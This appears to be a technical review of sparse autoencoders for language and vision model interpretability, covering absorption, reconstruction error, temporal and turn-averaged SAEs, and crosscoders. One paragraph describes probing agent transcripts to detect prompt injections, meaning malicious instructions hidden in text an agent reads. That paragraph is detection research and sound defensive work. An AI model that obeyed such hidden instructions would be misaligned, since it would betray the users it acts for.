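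This matters because an SAE has a limited number of latents. If every concept were a simple on/off direction, an SAE with N latents would do best to assign one to each of the N most common concepts. But each extra latent assigned to a manifold reduces the loss slightly. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a thousand times as many latents would find only about 250 times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold among ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

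Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs use up latents in this way. When points on their artificial shapes also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. The day-of-the-week circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius, depending on the strength of the representation, so they may use up few latents.

Still, real dictionaries seem to break continuous concepts into pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs mix the two solutions, with neither a compact group of latents that spans the shape nor a clean division into regions, which they call dilution. Shi and colleagues report that most of the dictionaries they tested in Llama 3.1 8B had some latents for particular decades and others for the final digit of the year. We would learn little about how the model represents years from a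 correct label for one of these latents.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several more specific ones. The training objective can favour splitting even when there are no finer concepts to find, so a split is not enough to show that the dictionary has discovered any. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with data generated from only two features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

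Absorption is a subtler error, in which a general latent switches off because a more specific latent already writes its direction. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short", and the word "short" activates both. Chanin and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, compare two dictionaries that both reconstruct every input perfectly. One has a separate latent for each direction. In the other, the "short" latent writes both directions, and the S latent's encoder subtracts the "short" direction, so the S latent's activation on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0.

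| Input | Separate latents (S, "short") | Penalty | After absorption (S, "short") | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the "short" latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

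Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. One latent matched a supervised probe for words that begin with S quite well (an F₁ score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active on that word, although its direction barely resembled the probe's (a cosine of 0.12). Setting this second latent to zero reduced the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. Removing the probe's direction from the latent eliminated the effect.

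The S latent's top activations are all on words that start with S, so someone who checked them would accept the label. They would be wrong, though, to conclude from the latent's failure to activate on "short" that the model had not represented the word's first letter. Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 35% and rose with both width and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and were measured only on spelling, so they may not apply to other concepts.

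Conversely, several latents can write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026) call this feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of "aim" by about 0.6. Counting latents would therefore overstate how many different things the dictionary can write.

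### Dictionaries that disagree

If latents were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should add missing units and leave the old ones intact. In tests by Leask and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, adding novel latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

But the larger dictionary's latents weren't basic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. It explained 55% of the directions' variance using 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. Many latents thus appear to be combinations of others, and no single dictionary size gives a canonical list. But the test decomposed the SAE's weights without intervening on the model, so it doesn't show which units the model uses, if any.

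Retraining at the same size gives more agreement. When a small dictionary was trained from two random starting points, 94% of the latents in one version had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents tended to lie in subspaces that did reappear, so a group of latents can be reproducible even when its individual members are not.

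There is more reason to doubt the most active latents than the rest. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a latent's description and asking it to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. The gap is small and was not clear in two of the seven designs, but an average over all latents hides it. In the median SAE, the most active quarter also had 1.64 times its expected share of near-duplicate directions.

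### Competition between latents

In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends partly on the other latents' scores, so a concept can keep the same encoder score and still disappear from the code because other scores have risen. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. As they increased GPT-2 dictionaries from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and raised k along with the width, this rate fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents but stayed above 0.95 for common ones.

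Varying the two settings separately showed that k was responsible. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while width made little difference. At the largest width, the same change reduced squared reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. A larger k lets in latents whose scores lie close together near the cutoff, where a slight change in wording can reorder them. Some rare latents may track wording and ought to change with a paraphrase, so the ideal rate is not necessarily 1. But such latents alone don't explain why the rate depends so strongly on k.

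Narrow dictionaries violate independence in another way. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, it can reduce its error by merging concepts that often occur together, which researchers call hedging.

### The shapes an encoder can separate

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives this limit from the region of activation space where each latent is active.

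| Design | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

If a model represents cold, warm and hot as three successive points on a line, a ReLU latent can be active for hot alone, or for warm and hot together, but not for warm alone, because no flat boundary separates warm from both of the others. A TopK SAE has trouble separating the points if they differ only in their distance from the origin, because they then lie in the same direction. It also uses the same number of latents, k, for every input, although a day of the week may need two dimensions and another concept only one.

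Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on real activations, and found that SAEs missed concepts whose arrangement broke the SAEs' assumptions. SpaDE, an SAE they designed for such arrangements, found concepts that the others had missed. This limit applies to single latents, and a group of latents may still carry the information. If one SAE design finds a concept in a model and another doesn't, the difference may come from the encoders.

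### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE leaves an error, x − x̂, that its latents don't describe. In Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs with up to about 34 million latents explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708m^−0.317, where m is the number of latents. This formula, which Shi and colleagues reproduce, gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. The share approaches 18.6% as m grows, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested.

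An SAE's reconstruction error has structure. A linear function of the original activation predicted the size of the error well (R² between 0.70 and 0.95) and its individual coordinates less well (0.15 to 0.72). Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same texts as smaller ones. The error may contain rare concepts that the dictionary lacks, dense structure that is heavily penalized because it is active on most inputs, and errors that the SAE itself introduces. For example, the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate a concept's strength even when a latent has exactly the right direction. If the concept has strength 1, the latent has activation z, and the penalty has weight λ, then the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2.

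The variance an SAE leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it misses. In one model, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Components with little variance can also have large effects, so an SAE with a small error could still miss something important. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that held only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector. Swapping this component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%.

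### Weak and strong versions of the feature hypothesis

The weak feature hypothesis holds that models represent many concepts as directions. The strong version holds that they use directions to represent everything they compute with, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If the strong version were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model.

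Good evidence supports the weak version, including successful interventions on single directions, but many examples of linear concepts do not show that all concepts are linear. A larger dictionary also does not necessarily match the model's own scheme more closely. In the earlier example of four colours and four shapes, a model could use eight directions while a large SAE learned sixteen latents, one for each coloured shape. With enough latents, an SAE could memorise its training data.

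A system can also follow a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere. A calculator gives the same result for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 because of how it adds, but no part of it represents the principle that order doesn't matter. Similarly, a model might consistently pursue some outcome through many separate habits, without having a direction that represents the goal. Some directions may also hold intermediate results that make sense only to someone who knows the next step of the computation, so their top activations would look like an arbitrary mixture.

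Defenders of SAEs can accept all this, since the weak version is enough for finding examples of what a model represents. The strong version is needed to conclude that a model is safe after listing every latent and checking that none is dangerous.

### Trained SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can be used to tell if an SAE has found real features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance,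 but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

For real activations, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they partly or completely fixed the encoder or decoder at random values. They summarise the results as follows:

| Test | Trained SAE | Constrained baseline |
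|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in reading a named concept from few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might change the country a model associates with Paris from France to Japan, then check that the model still associates Paris with the French language.

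The comparison is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than the table suggests. The strongest baseline let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction was at least 0.8, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could come from training. With fixed decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. The encoder still learned when to activate each latent, which helps explain why the labels remained accurate. Shi and colleagues also point to a test on a specific circuit, in which an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones.

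Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, and the evidence supports that reading. A high score isn't enough to establish that a latent matches one of the model's own features, but the near-ties don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

### Tests against human concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison for image models. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for latents active on the same images that people had labelled with an attribute, such as a striped belly. They tried the best single latent and a group of up to three, counting the attribute as present if any latent in the group was active.

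Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did, as expected if SAEs split concepts. All of the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the latents isolated only part of the information present. The grouping rule can combine latents that each cover some cases of a concept, such as striped bellies on different species, but it can't combine a latent for stripes with one for bellies, because detecting a striped belly requires both to be active at once. The tests may therefore understate what groups of latents contain.

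To check that a match wasn't a coincidence, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one object from a scene, then measured whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. Untrained SAEs scored near zero on this test, but they scored about the same as trained ones on a common measure of whether each latent has a single meaning. The baselines of Korznikov and colleagues had some training, so the two results are compatible.

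Adding latents did not reliably help. On the bird photographs, the match with human labels peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, 256 for the nested Matryoshka design and 2,048 for TopK. But TopK's response to the edited images peaked with far fewer latents and then fell sharply, so its larger dictionaries probably owed many of their matches to correlations with something else in the image.

### SAE latents as useful summaries

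If latents are summaries of activations and not the model's own units, their value depends on the task. For concepts that someone can name in advance, simpler methods usually work better. In a comparison on 500 concepts by Shi and colleagues, supervised directions detected the concepts better than latents did. For steering a model towards a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and latents scored 0.165. Choosing the latents with supervision later raised their steering score considerably, but it was still lower than the score for prompting.

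SAEs have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for, because they can suggest candidates to test by intervention. For example, Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find the day circles, even though no single latent represents a circle.

Editing can also work without the right units, as long as people can tell which latents to remove. Marks and colleagues tested a method called SHIFT on a classifier that was meant to identify professions but was trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They found 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier. A person read the latents' top activations and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents left it at 24%. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised it only from 18% to 50%, but retraining the classifier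 on the edited activations raised it to 93%, the same as training on balanced data. The person had to know that gender was the problem, but didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

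## Concepts that extend over many tokens

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's reply is evasive. Each sentence may be true and ordinary, with the evasion apparent only in the reply as a whole. An ordinary SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so it has no code for the whole reply. With 20 active latents per token, a 300-token reply produces 6,000 latent activations, and the auditor has to choose a rule for combining them, such as adding them up or taking the highest. A latent may well track evasiveness, since attention gives later tokens information about earlier ones, but the training objective does not favour latents that describe the whole reply.

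### Independence over time

For a text of T tokens, an SAE's loss is a sum over positions:

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) )

Here xₜ is the activation at position t, zₜ is its sparse code and R is the sparsity penalty. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this loss as a Bayesian estimate. Minimising it gives the most probable codes for the observed activations, if the squared error stands for the likelihood and the penalty for the prior. Since the penalty is a sum over positions, the prior is a product:

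P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The objective therefore assumes that the codes at different positions are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position. In a TopK SAE, this number is always k.

Neither assumption suits a text in which context accumulates. Late in a detective story, an activation may carry the setting, the suspects and the current speaker as well as the current word. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations at a given position occupy across many texts, and found that the number rose steadily with position. They also found that the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, far more than the share of about 22% that 500 unrelated vectors would capture of a random vector in a space of 2,304 dimensions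 (the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations).

They also prove that if an SAE is allowed no more active latents than the number of dimensions along which the activations vary locally, and it still reconstructs accurately, it must give different codes to some activations that lie arbitrarily close together. A gradual change in the story could then appear as one set of latents switching off and another switching on.

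The prior is only a preference, so an SAE can keep a latent active for a whole passage if reconstructing the activations requires it, although the sparsity penalty applies at every token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a latent's direction stays raised after the latent has been active. In natural documents it decayed roughly as τ^−0.32, where τ is the number of tokens since the latent was active. In documents spliced together from unrelated sentences, the exponent was about −0.9. These fits imply that 23% of the signal present after one token remains after 100 tokens in natural text, and less than 2% in spliced text.

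Ignoring this persistence barely increases reconstruction error. When Luo and colleagues let the previous token's latents help reconstruct the current activation, the error fell by only 0.4–0.9%. Modelling time is therefore worthwhile mainly if it makes the latents more useful to people.

Four recent designs replace the independence assumption with something else:

| Design | What it assumes instead |
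|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Neighbouring tokens share their high-level content |
| Temporal feature analysis | Part of each activation can be built from earlier ones, and only the rest is independent |
| Persistent SAE | Each latent fades at its own fixed rate |
| Turn-averaged SAE | A turn's average activation describes the turn |

### Slow and fast latents

The temporal SAE, from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserves 20% of its latents for high-level content. These must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the remaining latents then fill in what is missing. An extra term in the loss acts only on the high-level codes:

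−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and j runs over all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training batch. The term is small when a token's code is more similar to the previous token's code than to codes from other pairs. This comparison prevents the SAE from minimising the term by giving every token the same code.

Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness as each latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, so lower values mean smoother latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE's high-level latents averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for those in a Matryoshka SAE, and both SAEs explained 75% of the variance. The low-level latents were less smooth than the Matryoshka SAE's (0.15 against 0.12), so the average over all latents hardly changed. Training had mostly separated slowly changing latents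 from quickly changing ones. This separation may also be fragile, because when Luo and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M, the high-level latents were less smooth than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11).

The temporal SAE's extra loss term rewards something close to smoothness, so probes are better evidence than smoothness that its latents capture meaning. On exam questions, its latents predicted the exam subject and the question each token came from better than ordinary SAEs' latents did, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy on identifying the question by 0.11 and lowered it on parts of speech by 0.10. The temporal SAE divides its latents into only two groups, slow-changing and fast-changing, and the designer sets the size of each in advance.

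Lubana and colleagues' temporal feature analysis splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer builds the "predictable" part as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse code describes the "novel" remainder. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code. The name "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the current activation helps set the attention weights. The method therefore finds what the context can express about the current token, which is easier than predicting the token's activation from context alone.

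The main test used a Fourier transform to split the model's activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then measured how similar each code was to each half, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In stories with clear scene changes, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases and grouped tokens largely by word. There is less evidence that the model uses the predictable part. Lubana and colleagues gave the model random walks over a network of nine everyday words, then replaced the last word's predictable code with another word's. The model's next predictions changed as the word network implied for four of the nine words. Swapping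 the other codes did not produce this change for any word.

The predictable part is also hard to interpret. In the version Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the combined code had about 3,700 active entries per token, so it shows a passage's overall structure better than it identifies individual concepts. Training sometimes failed on Llama models until Lubana and colleagues changed the novel code's activation function. In a late layer, the novel part dominated, and they suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit late layers, where the model has to choose its next token.

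### A timescale for each latent

The persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns how long each latent should last. At every token the encoder produces a sparse activation aⱼ for latent j, which updates a running state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. Training sets each λⱼ between 0 and 0.999, and a high value helps only if the latent's past is useful for reconstructing later activations. Most latents were fast, and a few were slow. The fast latents tracked strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while the slow ones tracked subjects such as cosmology.

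In one test they joined four sentences on biology, physics, business ethics and government, and compared the codes of tokens within and across subjects. For the slowest 1% of latents, the average similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. This gap was 0.14 for the temporal SAE's high-level latents, and only 0.03 for the sparse activations of the same slow latents before the running average was applied. Almost all of the separation in this example therefore comes from the averaging, which makes neighbouring tokens alike whatever they contain. However, Luo and colleagues report that adding a running average to an already trained SAE works less well than learning the latents and timescales together.

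A more practical test used prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The researchers replayed agents' transcripts through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents detected injections best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance, while slow latents kept a clearer signal.

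The running state can't fully explain this for every slow latent. The slowest example Luo and colleagues list for Gemma has λ = 0.918, which halves an activation's influence about every eight tokens and leaves almost nothing after 350. At the cap of 0.999, the half-life would be 693 tokens. Latents with λ far below the cap must become active again later in the text, presumably because Gemma's own activations still carry the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms contribute.

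### One code for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) come closest to addressing the auditor's question in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They average a model's activations over all the tokens in a turn of conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the averages, so each turn gets a single code. Averaging tends to cancel details that vary from word to word and keeps whatever is present throughout the turn. An SAE trained on single tokens reconstructed the turn averages less accurately, with a squared error of 0.355 as a share of their squared length, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE.

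In one example, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). One of the turn-averaged latents for this reply was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the labels for the ordinary SAE's latents covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Being wrong is plausibly a property of the whole reply. But Der and colleagues picked the example by hand, and the texts they show for this latent are all wrong answers to nearly the same puzzle. The latent could be detecting a kind of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong.

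They also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns, with a language model as judge. The judge compared two lists of latent labels with a summary of the turn and rated the turn-averaged list more complete in 87.9% of comparisons. Using only the labels, it identified the right turn out of ten 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% of the time with the ordinary latents with the highest activation at any single token. Averaging keeps the general character of a turn but loses details that help distinguish it from others.

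The first result depends on the judge. When the start of its answer was filled in, the same judge chose the turn-averaged list only 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. Another model favoured that list with or without this prefill. A comparison of text embeddings, which needs no judge, also slightly favoured turn-averaged latents (0.663, against 0.647 for ordinary latents summed over the turn).

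Der and colleagues chose averaging rather than smoothness partly because conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs are often active at scattered positions. If these latents are scattered, the temporal SAE's premise that neighbouring tokens should have similar high-level codes describes the text better than it describes the model.

### Scattered latents in images

Vision transformers also have latents that are active at scattered positions. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP image model. The latents they named "Despair" and "Yawning animal" were active on patches far apart in the image, and the patch where they were most active was often irrelevant. In one image, "Despair" peaked on a background patch.

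To find what drives such a latent, they trace its activation backwards with a method called AttnLRP. It divides the activation's value among the inputs of the SAE's encoder, then among the inputs of each transformer layer in turn, following the attention weights, until every image patch has a share. They call the resulting map the latent's instance-specific effective receptive field. For the "Despair" image, the map highlighted spilled pills. For a latent named "Three", the active patches looked arbitrary, but the traced patches covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

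The latent's activation generally recovered faster when they revealed an image's patches in the traced order of importance than when they ranked the patches by how active the latent was on each. This supports the view that the traced patches are the source of the latent's activation, but a person still names the latent after looking at a few pictures. A map that highlights spilled pills fits a latent for pills as well as one for despair. The map for "Three" has the same limitation as an attribution map of contrast, because it marks the three objects but their number isn't a property of any single object.

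### Strong signals at a few tokens

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that many labelled concepts are best read from a few high-scoring tokens, not from many tokens together as the designs that smooth or average suggest. They scored each token by its inner product with a concept's vector, and compared tokens that people had labelled as part of the concept with tokens from examples without it. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the labelled tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the others. Yet most images that contained a concept had at least one token above that threshold. The researchers call these extreme tokens SuperActivators.

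A detector can therefore use only the highest score. The table gives F₁ scores for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, with the layer and threshold for each vector-based method tuned on separate data.

| Dataset | Highest token | Average | Class token | Last token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
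| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of labelled tokens could pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch more labelled tokens let in too much noise.

Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention heads that both search for a concept and write it back. If sᵢ is the concept's score at token i, such a head changes it to

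sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

where the attention weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), and λ and γ are the strengths of the head's writing and searching. Take 100 tokens, of which 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and set λ = γ = 1. After one step the scores are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the bottom two values has grown by 13% and the gap between the top two by 57%, because a token that already scores high attends more to other high-scoring tokens. After many such steps the highest scores even out again, but they expect real models to end before that happens. Heads of this kind exist for every concept they studied, and removing them shrank the gaps more than removing random heads did. The theory starts from scores that are already uneven and doesn't explain how they became so.

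### Wide evidence, narrow readout

A concept can thus depend on a large part of the input and still be readable at only a few positions. Attention gathers evidence from across the input and writes the result to particular tokens, as when Pythia stores sentiment at commas. In the "Despair" image, the pills supply the evidence and the background patch holds the result. Persistent SAEs also fit this pattern. Their slow latents become active disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, and only the running state spreads the signal over the passage.

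Whether to average the token scores or take their maximum depends on how the model represents the concept. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens whose scores for a concept vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far two kinds of signal shift the average and the maximum, in units of the random variation of each.

| Signal | Shift in the average | Shift in the maximum |
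|---|---|---|
| 5 units at three tokens | 0.9 | About 8 |
| 0.5 units at every token | 8.7 | About 1.3 |

Averaging over tokens would probably miss the first signal, and taking the maximum would probably miss the second. The concepts on which the maximum did best were mostly objects, materials, emotions and parts of an argument, which people can mark on particular patches or words. Evasiveness has no such span, and a model could represent it either way, so an auditor would have to try both the average and the maximum. Looking only at extreme tokens also matters less when the concepts are SAE latents. Goldberg and colleagues found that detection with these latents worked about equally well with a small or a large share of the active tokens, probably because the sparsity penalty had already removed most of the weak activations.

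## Features and mechanisms spread over several layers

Temporal and turn-averaged SAEs combine information from many tokens, but each still takes its activations from a single layer. A concept present in the residual stream at layer 10 may have been added at layer 2 and remained unchanged, been added at layer 2 and strengthened by every layer since, or been built up from parts added by several layers. An SAE trained only on layer 10 could have the same latent in all three cases.

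### Persistence, amplification and joint construction

Suppose a concept's direction has strength 3 in the residual stream after layer 3. If the concept persists, layer 1 writes all 3 units and the later layers do not change them. If the later layers amplify it, layer 1 writes 1 unit, and layers 2 and 3 each detect the concept in the stream and add another. If the layers build it jointly, each one computes it independently from the input and adds 1 unit.

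| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 3, without layer 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Amplified | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Jointly built | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The strengths alone can't distinguish amplification from joint construction. Removing layer 1's contribution can, because the later layers then have nothing to amplify.

Separate SAEs on each layer's residual stream would duplicate a concept that persists or is amplified across layers, because each SAE would learn its own latent for it. When several layers build a concept together, the output of any single layer may not be enough to identify it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this cross-layer superposition, meaning that the neurons that together represent a concept are spread over several layers.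 They consider this natural in a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the next layer can work almost in parallel with it.

The earlier example of three concepts as arrows on a flat disc shows what a single-layer dictionary would miss. Let one layer write the horizontal coordinate and the next layer the vertical one:

| Concept present | Earlier layer's output | Later layer's output |
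|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A dictionary trained only on the earlier layer's output can't separate concepts 2 and 3, and one trained only on the later layer's output can't separate concept 1 from an empty input. A dictionary trained on both can recover all three if the concepts rarely occur together. An SAE on the residual stream after both layers could also recover them, but it wouldn't show that two layers had built them.

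### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to learn one dictionary for several layers. Let x⁽ˡ⁾ be the activation at layer l for one token. The crosscoder computes

z = f(Σₗ W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾ + b)

x̂⁽ˡ⁾ = c⁽ˡ⁾ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers before the function f determines which latents are active. Each latent then has a single activation, zᵢ, which scales a separate direction dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ in every layer. Training minimises

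Σₗ ‖x⁽ˡ⁾ − x̂⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖

so a latent incurs a penalty for every layer it writes to, in proportion to the length of its direction there. With a single layer and directions of length 1, this is the ordinary SAE loss. Since the directions can differ between layers, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, whichever way it points.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of crosscoders with two features that persist through five layers. The model combines them into a third feature, present in the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs for each layer need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. Most of the causal links between the 13 SAE latents only connect a feature to itself one layer later.

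They then trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's activity equally accurately. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder took about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

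Most of the crosscoder's latents had their longest direction in one layer. The length sometimes dropped abruptly in the layers on either side, but more often it shrank gradually, and many latents had substantial directions in most or all layers. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window widened, so no particular number of layers stood out as a feature's natural span.

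The directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even where a latent remained strong. A feature that merely stayed in the stream would keep its direction, so persistence alone doesn't explain the drift. The explanation could still be fairly simple, since MLP blocks seem to pass on many features unchanged except for their direction. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that gradual growth is consistent with amplification as well as joint construction. We can't tell which is happening from the lengths of a latent's directions, just as we can't from the strengths 1, 2, 3 in the table.

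### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes the activations in several layers but not the computation that produces them. A transcoder comes closer, because it predicts an MLP block's output from its input, and its latents can then stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

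a⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = D(1, l)a⁽¹⁾ + D(2, l)a⁽²⁾ + … + D(l, l)a⁽ˡ⁾

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer l, ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ is the predicted output of block l, and D(k, l) holds the directions that latents from layer k write into that output.

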